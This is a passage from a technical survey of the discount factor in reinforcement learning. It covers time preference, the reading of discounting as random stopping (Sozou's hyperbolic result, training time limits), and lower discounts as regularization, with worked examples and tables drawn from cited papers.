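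The discounted model can mislead an agent that hasn't found the best policy. Suppose a learning algorithm has found only two policies for an agent on the high path: stay there forever, or jump to the middle and stay there. Pitis gives their true utilities as 50 and −2. Under the model with γ = 0.9, their values are −30 and −20, so the agent jumps and loses 52 points of utility, even though the model's optimal policy is correct. This matters in practice because learning algorithms often have to choose between imperfect policies.

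### When does a goal reduce to a discounted sum?

The reward hypothesis, which goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from the goal, which they represent as a set of preferences over histories, or sequences of observations and actions. They then look for the conditions under which a reward that depends only on the latest transition can express those preferences.

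Besides the four expected-utility axioms, they need one more. Take two histories A and B and put the same transition t in front of both. The axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t but not on A or B. (They state it in terms of lotteries, which avoids assuming the utility function u in advance.) A goal reduces to a discounted sum of such rewards if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. It reduces to the ordinary discounted return only if γ(t) is also the same number below 1 for every transition.

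Some simple goals fail the test, so no reward for single transitions can express them. Suppose an agent passes through two states, with the same two actions available in each, and the goal is to take a different action in the second state than in the first. The first action determines which second action is better, but γ(t) can only shrink the difference in value between two continuations, not reverse its sign. Including the first action in the state solves this, because the reward can then depend on whether the two actions differ.

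A richer state would also fix the cliff example. If the state recorded how many steps the agent had spent on each path, a designer could adjust the rewards in a model with γ = 0.9 to reproduce all the assigned utilities from the start of the walk. But γ would then no longer measure anyone's time preference, because the rewards would contain part of it. Lattimore and Hutter discuss the extreme case, with no explicit discount, where the environment captures both the preference for early rewards and the risk of delay. This allows more complex preferences than a discount function can express, but it only works in environments where expected future reward eventually fades.

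### Objections from psychology and ethics

People often don't choose as the discounted utility model predicts. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the model "has little empirical support". He replies that a normative model, which describes how a rational agent should choose, need not describe how people do choose. People have limited time and mental capacity, and they regularly violate other standards of rationality too. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish people's goals from their behavior in pursuing them.

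This reply is sound within limits, but it changes the justification for the model. Someone who accepts it can't justify a particular γ by pointing to how people choose. It also doesn't answer the cliff example's objection to a fixed γ, which concerns preferences that satisfy Pitis's own standard of rationality, or help an engineer infer a person's γ from their choices. The person in the hyperbolic example takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which implies a daily γ below 0.909, but their choice between days 30 and 31 implies a γ above 0.909.

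The ethical objection is that preferring sooner rewards is itself a mistake. Strotz reports that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, writing in 1928, thought all dates should have equal weight. Strotz answers that equal weighting becomes meaningless when a limited stock of goods has to serve endless generations, because each generation's equal share would be nothing. This is a difficulty for equal weights over an infinite future, but it gives no reason to think that later people matter less.

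Ramsey's objection is strongest when the later rewards go to other people. It has less force against a warehouse owner who discounts next year's profits because this year's can earn interest. At 5 percent interest, $100 next year is worth about $95 today to someone who can save or borrow at that rate, whether or not that person is impatient.

### Whose preference is it?

In a designed system, γ can record the designer's preferences without describing anything inside the agent. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which a designer has the goal and a different agent pursues it. The designer can give the agent the rewards and discounts separately, or multiply each reward by its discount in advance. Bowling and colleagues adopt the second arrangement, in which the discount is part of the designer's goal and the agent only adds up the rewards it receives.

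A human designer's answer also depends on when someone asks. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of individuals with conflicting interests. He would trust a person's decisions about how to divide resources between future dates if none of those dates is close. Considering only distant dates avoids a hyperbolic discounter's strongest impatience, but it still doesn't yield a single γ. With k = 0.2, the implied daily factor is 0.972 between days 30 and 31, and 0.997 between days 300 and 301.

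### How could someone measure it?

Samuelson proposed an experiment to measure a person's discount rate, π. The person receives a sum of money to spend over a fixed period and earns interest at rate r on whatever is left. The best spending plan satisfies U′(x) = λe^((π−r)t), where U′(x) is the extra satisfaction from a little more spending and λ is a constant. If r equals π, the right-hand side stays constant, so the person spends at a constant rate. An experimenter could therefore vary r until spending is even, at which point r equals π.

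Fievet points to a 1982 result by Fishburn and Rubinstein that many pairs of discount rate and utility function can represent the same preferences over single, dated rewards. For example, γ = 0.9 with a utility of x ranks all positive rewards exactly as γ = 0.81 with a utility of x² does, because 0.81ᵗx² is the square of 0.9ᵗx. A low γ alone therefore doesn't prove that someone is impatient. Choices between streams of several rewards can separate impatience from the shape of the utility function, if the additive model holds.

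Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs rewards and discounts from preferences between lotteries. In a simple case, a desirable transition can happen once or twice in a row. If once is worth 1, twice is worth 1 + γ. If a person finds having it once for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives it twice with probability p and otherwise not at all, then p(1+γ) = 1, so γ = 1/p − 1. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to p = 0.526, and a γ of 0.99 to p = 0.5025. Few people could state p precisely enough to distinguish a γ of 0.99 from 0.991, but Pitis notes that this difference changes the value of a constant, endless income by more than 10 percent.

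An observer can also try to infer γ from an agent's behavior. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, studies this problem when the agent's policy and rewards are known. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. The second option is worth γ/(1−γ), so an agent that chooses it must have a γ of at least 1/2, but an observer can't tell from this choice whether γ is 0.6 or 0.999.

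More complicated tasks can narrow the range of possible γ, but usually not to a single number. In Kaelbling and colleagues' three-action example, an agent that picks the second action could have any γ from about 0.585 to 0.909, so 1/(1−γ) could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11 steps. The range widens if the agent may be slightly suboptimal. At γ = 0.9, the third action is worth only 1 percent less than the second, so a small error could explain either choice.

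If the rewards are also unknown, an observer cannot infer γ from optimal behavior. For every γ below 1, including 0, there are rewards that make the same policy optimal.

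## Does discounting express a chance that the process will stop?

An agent that doesn't prefer sooner rewards still has a reason to discount later ones if the process might stop before they arrive. Under the right conditions, this chance of stopping leads to the same formula as impatience.

### Why a chance of stopping acts like a discount

Suppose that after each step the process stops for good with probability 1−γ, regardless of the state or the agent's past actions. The agent maximizes expected total reward without discounting.

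1. The first reward always arrives. The nth reward arrives only if the process survives n−1 chances of stopping, which has probability γ^(n−1).
2. Stopping is independent of everything else, so the nth reward adds γ^(n−1) · E[r_n] to the expected total.
3. Adding these contributions gives

E[total] = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return, so an agent that maximizes the expected total reward under random stopping ranks policies exactly as a discounting agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the equality to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give it for every policy, state and first action in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*.

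The horizon measures also have a literal meaning under this interpretation. The expected number of rewards before the process stops is 1/(1−γ), and the half-life is the time it takes half of a large number of such processes to stop. The chance of stopping is the same at every step, so a process that has run for 1,000 steps is as likely to stop next as one that has just begun. The agent's plans therefore stay consistent over time.

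The idea dates back at least to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). At each step of a stochastic game, two players choose moves, which together with the current state determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In Shapley's version, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every step has a non-zero chance of ending the game, which keeps the expected payoff finite. If that chance is always at least s, the expected total can't exceed r_max/s. This is the earlier bound r_max/(1−γ) with s in place of 1−γ. Shapley's stop probabilities can differ between states and moves, so a single γ corresponds to the special case in which they are all equal. Later work removed the stop probabilities; the encyclopedia entry lists a 1957 paper by Gillette on games with "zero stop probabilities" and also covers games whose payoff is the long-run average per step.

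### The same mean with a different risk

Discounting is equivalent to random stopping only in expected value. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is exactly 10. Under random stopping, the total reward equals the number of steps the process lasts. Its mean is also 10, but its standard deviation is √γ/(1−γ), or about 9.5. The process stops after a single reward 10 percent of the time and lasts more than 20 steps 12 percent of the time.

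An agent that dislikes risk will treat these two cases differently. One way to model such an agent is the entropic risk measure,

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)],

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. The result is the certain amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For β = 0.5, the discounted stream is worth 10 and the randomly stopped one about 4.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) argues that the discount function and the attitude to risk should be chosen separately. In its example, an agent on a grid has to pick one of six targets, which are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 moves away. Each target has two equally likely payoffs, except the fourth, which always yields 20. With γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent picks the second target, an agent with β = 0.5 picks the third, and an agent with β = 1.5 picks the fourth.

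Their agents discount but face no risk of stopping. The table's last column gives the values for β = 0.5 if 0.8 is instead the chance of surviving each step.

| Target | Payoffs | Expected value, either reading | β = 0.5, discounting | β = 0.5, random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 16.00 | 1.39 | **1.02** |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | **17.92** | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 8.19 | **4.65** | 0.79 |
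| 4 | 20 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 6.04 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 0.18 |

The risk-averse agent that discounts prefers the third target because even its lower payoff is more than zero. Under random stopping, the agent can end up with nothing whichever target it chooses, so it goes to the first, where the chance of that is smallest, at 60 percent. An engineer who trains a risk-averse agent with γ = 0.8 to prepare it for a 20 percent chance of breakdown per step would therefore get the wrong behavior, even though discounting and random stopping give the same expected values.

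### When stopping depends on the state or the action

A constant γ can describe only a risk that is the same everywhere. Suppose a robot can take a short path of three steps or a long path of five, and either path gives a reward of 10 on the last step. The long path is safe, but on the short path the robot has a 20 percent chance of falling down the stairs after each step. It faces this risk twice before it gets the reward, so the short path is worth 10 · 0.8² = 6.4 and the long path is worth 10.

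With a constant γ, the short path is worth 10γ² and the long path 10γ⁴. The short path is worth more for every γ between 0 and 1, and they tie at γ = 1. Tuning γ therefore can't make the robot prefer the long, safe path. A constant γ also implies that the agent can't influence when the process stops, so it leaves out any incentive to prevent a shutdown.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) replaces the constant discount with a function γ(s, a, s′) of the state, action and next state. The weight of a reward is then the product of the discounts on the transitions before it. In the robot example, setting the discount to 0.8 on the dangerous transitions and 1 on the safe ones gives the correct values of 6.4 and 10. A modeler could get the same values by adding a terminal state for falls, but White prefers to keep the environment and the objective separate so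 that several tasks can share one description of the environment.

A discount of 0 on a transition ends the episode there, because later rewards then count for nothing. White illustrates this with a chain of three states, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and finishes by going right from the third state, which returns it to the first. Setting the discount to 0 on that transition makes each run a separate episode without needing a terminal state. Applying the 0 to every arrival in the first state instead would give wrong values, because the agent could then also finish by going left from the second state.

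White's experiment with a simulated taxi shows how an agent can exploit a discount of 0 applied in the wrong place. The taxi carries passengers between platforms and receives a reward of −1 on every step except successful pickups and drop-offs. White wanted to treat reaching the passenger as a subgoal. When the discount was 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup platform with the passenger inside, the taxi kept driving back there and never completed a trip. Each visit cut off all later penalties, so going back scored better than driving to the destination. When the discount was 0 only for the pickup itself, the taxi completed about 7.7 trips per 100 steps.

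The best policy in the experiment used a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, which let the taxi give some weight to the direction it would need to face afterwards. If this discount expressed a chance of stopping, the process would have a 90 percent chance of ending at each pickup. The process does not end at pickups, so here the discount is only a way to specify the task.

### When the stopping rate is unknown

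Suppose the process stops at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, but the agent doesn't know λ. For a given λ, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), which equals the geometric discount γ^t with γ = e^(−λ). To find the overall chance of survival, the agent has to average e^(−λt) over the possible values of λ.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this average can produce hyperbolic discounting. Let the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Then the chance of surviving until t is

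∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Over long delays, this chance falls much less than it would if the rate were known to be k. With k = 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 1/6, or about 17 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for a known rate of 0.05. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that λ is very low. Other beliefs about λ give different survival curves, such as (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) if λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k.

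This derivation explains the hyperbolic curve, but it doesn't justify the preference reversals that usually go with it. Survival is evidence that the hazard is low. After s steps, the agent's beliefs about λ are still exponential, but their mean has fallen to k/(1 + ks). In the earlier choice between $100 and $110 a day later, with k = 0.2, the estimated hazard falls to about 0.029 per day if both offers still stand after 30 days. The $110 is then worth about $107, which is more than $100, so the person should still wait for it, as planned. The preference reverses only if the person ignores the 30 days of evidence and still uses k = 0.2.

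### Hyperbolic agents in practice

Fedus and colleagues built a learning agent on Sozou's result. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit the usual Bellman equation, because the discount from one step to the next keeps changing. However, the hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of geometric ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

Their agent learns values for a number of different γ at once, using standard methods, and combines them with these weights.

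The first test of the method used Pathworld, where the agent makes one choice between several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has its own hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the path values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path, but its values for the other paths were wrong. For example, a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 under the hyperbolic formula, but 0.80 with γ = 0.975.

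Much of this advantage depends on having the right beliefs about the hazard. When the agent assumed half the true value of k, its error rose to 0.814, worse than the error with the best single γ. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong algorithm for playing Atari video games, and it improved results on 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of values and chose actions using a single γ did about as well. The gain seems to come from learning several horizons at once, which probably helps the network represent the game, rather than from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions. The researchers didn't find this surprising, since Atari games contain little of the uncertain hazard that the method addresses.

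Moghimi and colleagues object that the agent's policy ignores how much time has passed, although the best policy under hyperbolic discounting depends on it. This is the same problem as ignoring the evidence from 30 days of survival. They report better results on Atari games with an agent whose policy accounts for elapsed time.

### Why a training time limit is not an ending

Engineers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and restart it from another state, so that the agent sees more varied situations. If the real task continues, this cut-off is unrelated to the chance of losing later rewards. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found that common implementations still treat the cut-off as a real ending.

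The error arises in the value estimates. After an ordinary step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the current state toward r + γV(s′). After a real ending, it uses r alone, since no more rewards will come. If it also uses r alone at a time limit, it wrongly treats all rewards beyond the limit as zero. For example, if a task has a single state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ = 0.99, the state's value is 100. If training stops every 200 steps and the algorithm treats these stops as real endings, the estimate settles at about 67, as if γ were 0.985.

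In larger tasks, the mistake isn't equivalent to lowering γ, because the apparent chance of stopping depends on the policy. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps has an apparent 1/T chance per step of the episode ending there, while an agent that always leaves at once never experiences an ending there. The remedy is to keep using r + γV(s′) at a time limit. With this change, an agent trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps could then keep hopping for at least a million steps.

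Some tasks end at a fixed time, so the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but an agent that can't tell how much time remains does best by never jumping. Hopper agents that could see the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain distance, which would be disastrous if the task continued. A fixed deadline therefore differs from random stopping, where the agent never knows in advance which step will be the last.

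### When the reading is literally true

The stopping interpretation is literally true when the process has a known, constant chance of ending at each step, the agent can't affect that chance, no rewards follow the end, and only the expected total reward matters. Dewanto and Gallagher give examples such as an engine failure caused by the weather, or someone shutting down a robot for reasons unrelated to its behavior. Even these may fit only roughly. For example, storms are more likely in some months than in others.

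When this interpretation does apply, the model should count the risk of stopping only once. If a simulator already ends episodes at random with the correct probability, discounting for the same risk would count it twice. If the agent's owner also prefers sooner rewards, γ should be the product of the discount factor for that preference and the probability of survival. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, whose machine survives each step with probability 0.98, should use a γ of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. An observer can infer only this product from a risk-neutral agent's choices, not how much of the discounting is due to impatience.

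In many applications, treating discounting as a chance of stopping is only an analogy. OpenAI Five's final γ would imply that a game lasts 14 minutes on average, about a third of the actual average. Unlike in the stopping model, the teams' play affected when a game ended. The winning team also received its reward for winning when the game ended, whereas stopping in the model only takes away future rewards.

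## Is discounting only a computational convenience?

An engineer may set γ below 1 even though the process never stops and its owner values late rewards as much as early ones. Here γ represents neither a preference nor a risk that the process will end. It can still make the problem easier to solve, and an agent with little data may earn more by the owner's standard if it plans with a lower γ. But lowering γ can also change which policy is best, sometimes with disastrous results.

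### Errors that shrink with every sweep

A common way to compute values is to start with arbitrary estimates and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each sweep replaces the estimate for every state s with E[r₁ + γV(s′)]. If every estimate is within e of the true value before a sweep, every estimate is within γe afterwards, because averaging over next states can't increase the largest error and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

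A single state with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9 has a true value of 10. Repeated sweeps from an initial estimate of 0 give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, with errors of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Reducing the error to 1 percent of its original size takes 44 sweeps, which is also the number of steps that contain 99 percent of the discount weight, so a longer horizon requires proportionally more computation. At γ = 1, the estimates increase by 1 with each sweep without converging.

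This guarantee doesn't depend on how the states connect. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove a version that lets γ differ between states, as long as it never exceeds some fixed number below 1. In any finite model with bounded rewards, the sweeps then converge to the same values from any starting estimates.

Without discounting, it matters how the states are connected. If a state leads only to itself and gives no reward, the Bellman equation at γ = 1 reduces to V = V, which every number satisfies. At γ = 0.9 it becomes V = 0.9V, which only V = 0 satisfies. Connections also matter for average reward. If a building has two rooms with no door between them, and one pays 1 per step while the other pays 2, the average depends on the starting room, so a method that assumes a single average for each policy will fail. The discounted value of each state is still well defined in this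 building.

### Less noise, more bias

Discounting also reduces noise when an agent learns from experience. Suppose each reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the discounted return then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at γ = 0.99 and 22.4 at γ = 0.999. An agent that averages returns needs almost ten times as many at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9 to reach the same precision.

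Lowering the discount factor introduces bias because it gives delayed effects less weight. An effect 50 steps after an action keeps 61 percent of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5 percent at γ = 0.9. More data doesn't remove this bias, because the agent is estimating the wrong quantity.

The same trade-off appears in an algorithm whose objective has no discount. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) describes GPOMDP, a method that estimates how a policy's average reward would change if its parameters changed slightly. GPOMDP credits each reward to the actions that came before it, with weight βᵏ for an action k steps earlier, where β is a discount factor used only in the estimator. As β approaches 1, the estimate's bias falls, but its variance grows roughly with 1/(1−β) because the method credits each reward to many actions that had nothing to do with it.

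*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) reports a test on a three-state chain, small enough to calculate the true gradient exactly. A larger β made the estimates noisier but left a smaller error after a long run. How low β can safely go depends on the environment. According to *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), a small β can still give reasonable bias if the process mixes rapidly, meaning that its starting state soon stops mattering. The effects of an action fade quickly in such a process anyway.

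### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

Besides saving time or data, a lower γ can produce better behavior, even with unlimited computing power, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate the evaluation discount, γ_eval, which is used to judge the results, from the planning discount, γ, which the agent uses to compute its policy. If the agent's model of the environment is exact, the best planning discount is γ_eval. If the agent has estimated the model from limited data, a lower planning discount may be better.

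An agent can either take a reward of 5 now and get nothing afterwards, or try a gamble that gives nothing now but, with probability p, leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, the gamble is worth 99p. If p is 0.03, the gamble is worth 2.97, so the agent should take the 5.

The agent doesn't know p, but it has seen the gamble ten times and uses the observed success rate as its estimate. There is a 26 percent chance that it has seen at least one success. If it has, its estimate is at least 0.1, and with a planning discount of 0.99 the gamble appears to be worth at least 9.9. With a planning discount of 0.9, the gamble appears to be worth only 9 times the estimate, so the agent would wrongly choose it only after at least six successes in ten, which almost never happens.

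The lower discount factor does harm if the gamble is actually good. If p is 0.1, the gamble is worth 9.9 and the agent should choose it. An agent that plans with 0.99 chooses it whenever it has seen a success, which happens in 65 percent of cases. An agent that plans with 0.9 almost always takes the 5.

### A bound on the loss

Jiang and colleagues define the planning loss as the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent computes, in whichever state that gap is largest. They measure both values in the real environment with γ_eval. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the agent knows them, and it has n samples of every action in every state. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

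loss ≤ r_max · [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2r_max/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2|S||A|N/δ)/(2n)).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount.

The first term is the bias. Lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ reduces the value of any policy by between 0 and r_max · (1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)). A policy that is best at γ can therefore fall short of the best policy at γ_eval by at most that upper limit. For an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.9, the limit is (100 − 10) · r_max, or 90r_max. This is a weak guarantee, since no policy can be worth more than 100r_max.

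The second term bounds the loss from errors in the model. It falls as n grows and rises steeply with γ, partly because N rises too. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (if there are no ties). As γ increases, the set of policies that can be optimal gains members and loses none. The proof shows that a policy that is optimal at 0.9 is also optimal at 0.99 if the world is changed so that, at each step, nothing happens with probability 10/11. For γ close enough to 1, N is at least |A|^(|S|−2). Jiang and colleagues describe this as "almost all" of the |A|^|S| possible policies, but with two actions the bound guarantees only a quarter of them.

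In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated N for random problems with ten states and two actions. N rose gradually with γ, and their fitted formula gives 1 at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. The table uses this formula to calculate the bound for γ_eval = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Planning discount | Bias term | Bound, n = 1,000 | Bound, n = 100,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
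|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.7 | 96.7 | **98.3** | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 104.9 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 139.9 | **86.0** | 81.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0 | 1,501 | 150.1 | **47.5** |

The γ that gives the lowest bound in each column moves toward γ_eval as the data increase. Arumugam and colleagues report that the bound is lowest at γ = 0.99 above 900,000 samples, which fits the table. They also report that it is lowest at γ = 0 below 50,000 samples, but this doesn't seem to follow from the formula, since with 1,000 samples the bound is already slightly lower at γ = 0.7 than at γ = 0.

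### What happens in experiments

Real losses follow the same pattern with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. For each problem, they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each with ten steps of random actions. The agent estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from these runs, then planned as if its estimates were correct.

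In a related test with known rewards, they compared how well each policy did in the estimated model and in the real environment. Raising the planning discount always improved the result in the model. In the real environment, the loss fell and then rose as the discount increased, and the discount with the lowest loss was higher when there was more data. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a learner fits chance features of its data as well as real patterns. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5 to 50 runs and also found that intermediate discounts did best.

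Even 50 runs contain only 500 steps, or about 25 for each combination of state and action. With so few samples, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, so it would be a poor guide to choosing a discount for these problems. The experiments are better evidence that a lower planning discount helps, but they cover only small, random environments. A short horizon could reduce performance much more in an environment where reward depends on a long, exact sequence of actions.

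Arumugam and colleagues also tried keeping γ at its full value and making the agent plan as though some fraction of its future actions would be random. The resulting loss curve was almost a mirror image of the one for γ, and loss was lowest at intermediate amounts of randomness. Lowering γ and adding randomness both make it harder for the agent to tailor a policy to errors in its model, and the benefit seems to come from this rather than from caring less about the future.

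How much an agent loses by planning with a short horizon also depends on how much its actions influence future states. If its actions don't affect the next state, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing, however high the evaluation discount factor is. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive bounds that take this influence into account. Their example is a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect how later ones turn out. They also argue that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state, as in most practical problems.

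If a low planning discount factor is meant to limit the harm from a poor model, it should rise as the model improves. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent uses data from earlier tasks to improve its initial model of each new one, which lets it plan further ahead with the same number of new samples. Such an agent may look impatient early on and patient later, even though its owner's preferences haven't changed.

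### A penalty in disguise

Regularization is the general name for techniques that reduce overfitting by pulling a learner toward simpler answers. For an agent that learns values directly, without a model, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which penalty a lower discount imposes. Their main case is temporal-difference learning, the update from the time-limit example, which moves V(s) part of the way toward r + γV(s′). The error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is equal to

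(γ/γ_eval) · [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s)], where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ).

The expression in brackets is the error at the full evaluation discount, except that the rewards are slightly larger and an extra term pulls V(s) toward zero. A penalty of λV(s)² would produce the same extra term. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as keeping 0.99, adding a penalty with λ = 0.05, multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and reducing the learning rate by about 9 percent.

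Amit and colleagues tested the effect on random 4-by-4 grids. With little data, a lower discount factor gave clearly better estimates of the values at γ_eval = 0.99. Keeping the discount factor at 0.99 and adding an ordinary penalty on large parameters helped about as much. Both methods worked best when the data covered the states evenly and when the process mixed slowly. An engineer can therefore protect against overfitting in such a problem without shortening the agent's horizon, although the two methods gave different results in some larger tasks that used neural networks.

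The disguised penalty is awkward because the agent applies it each time it visits a state, so the states it rarely visits, which it knows least about, receive little of it.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, find the same problem in agents that plan with an estimated model. They prove that lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ_eval and mixing every estimated transition distribution with a single shared one, which has weight ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval. The shared distribution adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state, so it can't affect any choice, and the remaining terms are those of the original model with a discount factor of (1−ε)γ_eval = γ. Planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore amounts to assuming that, with probability 1/11, the next state doesn't depend on the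 current state or action.

That assumption may be reasonable for an action the agent has tried ten times, but it makes less sense for one it has tried 1,000 times. In Bayesian terms, a weight of 1/11 amounts to adding one imaginary observation to the first action's data and 100 to the second's. A standard prior would add the same number to both. If it added ten, they would have a weight of 50 percent for the first action and 1 percent for the second.

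Rathnam and colleagues report that lowering the discount factor performs poorly when some actions have much more data than others, and that a uniform prior of fixed strength did better across their test environments. This matters in practice because low or zero planning discount factors are common in mobile health, medicine and education, where data are scarce. A low discount factor discards some of the best evidence in the data, which people using such systems may not realize if they assume it only plays down delayed effects.

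### Learning a discount for each state

If the best planning discount depends on how reliable the agent's predictions are, it could differ between states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that an agent learned more efficiently when it planned over shorter horizons in states where its model was less accurate. Wang and colleagues' method, AdaGamma, instead trains a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

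If the network that sets γ(s) is trained to reduce the error r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), it can do so by lowering γ(s), which makes the agent rely less on uncertain estimates of the future, without learning anything about the state. On one task, a network trained this way gave nearly every state a discount of about 0.911. AdaGamma avoids this by comparing r + γ(s)V(s′) with a multi-step return calculated with a separate reference discount that the network can't directly change. The discounts then had a mean of 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

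Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to SAC and PPO, two widely used learning algorithms, and compared it with a fixed γ of 0.99 on three simulated control tasks. The table gives the average rewards over five training runs.

| Task | SAC, fixed γ | SAC, AdaGamma | PPO, fixed γ | PPO, AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,908 | 412 | 477 |
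| Ant | 3,101 | 4,130 | 990 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma did better in every comparison, but some of the differences could be due to chance. With SAC on Ant, the standard deviations across runs were 748 and 1,155, so five runs are too few to be confident of a gain of about 1,000. The large gain on Humanoid is more convincing. AdaGamma also beat a fixed discount equal to the mean of its learned discounts, which suggests that varying the discount between states helped. On SafetyPointGoal1, however, the nearly constant discounts from the faulty training method lowered the reward only slightly, to about 26.4 from 27.2.

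The researchers, some of whom work at the retailer JD.com, also ran a four-week trial on its logistics platform, where the system decided which coupons to offer about a million users. Users in the AdaGamma group placed more orders as a result of its recommendations than users in the group with standard SAC, while total coupon subsidies were almost identical. The trial had only these two groups, so it can't show whether a better fixed discount would have worked just as well.

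### An optimal policy that never reaches the goal

A discount used only to keep total cost finite can select a policy that fails at the task completely. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0, and its goal is 5. At each step it moves left or right, and a step from state x costs x + 1. If it tries to move left from 0, it stays there at a cost of 1. Once it reaches the goal, it stops and incurs no further cost.

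Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 forever costs an unlimited amount. With a discount factor γ, the cost of staying is 1/(1−γ), and the cost of walking to the goal is

1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴.

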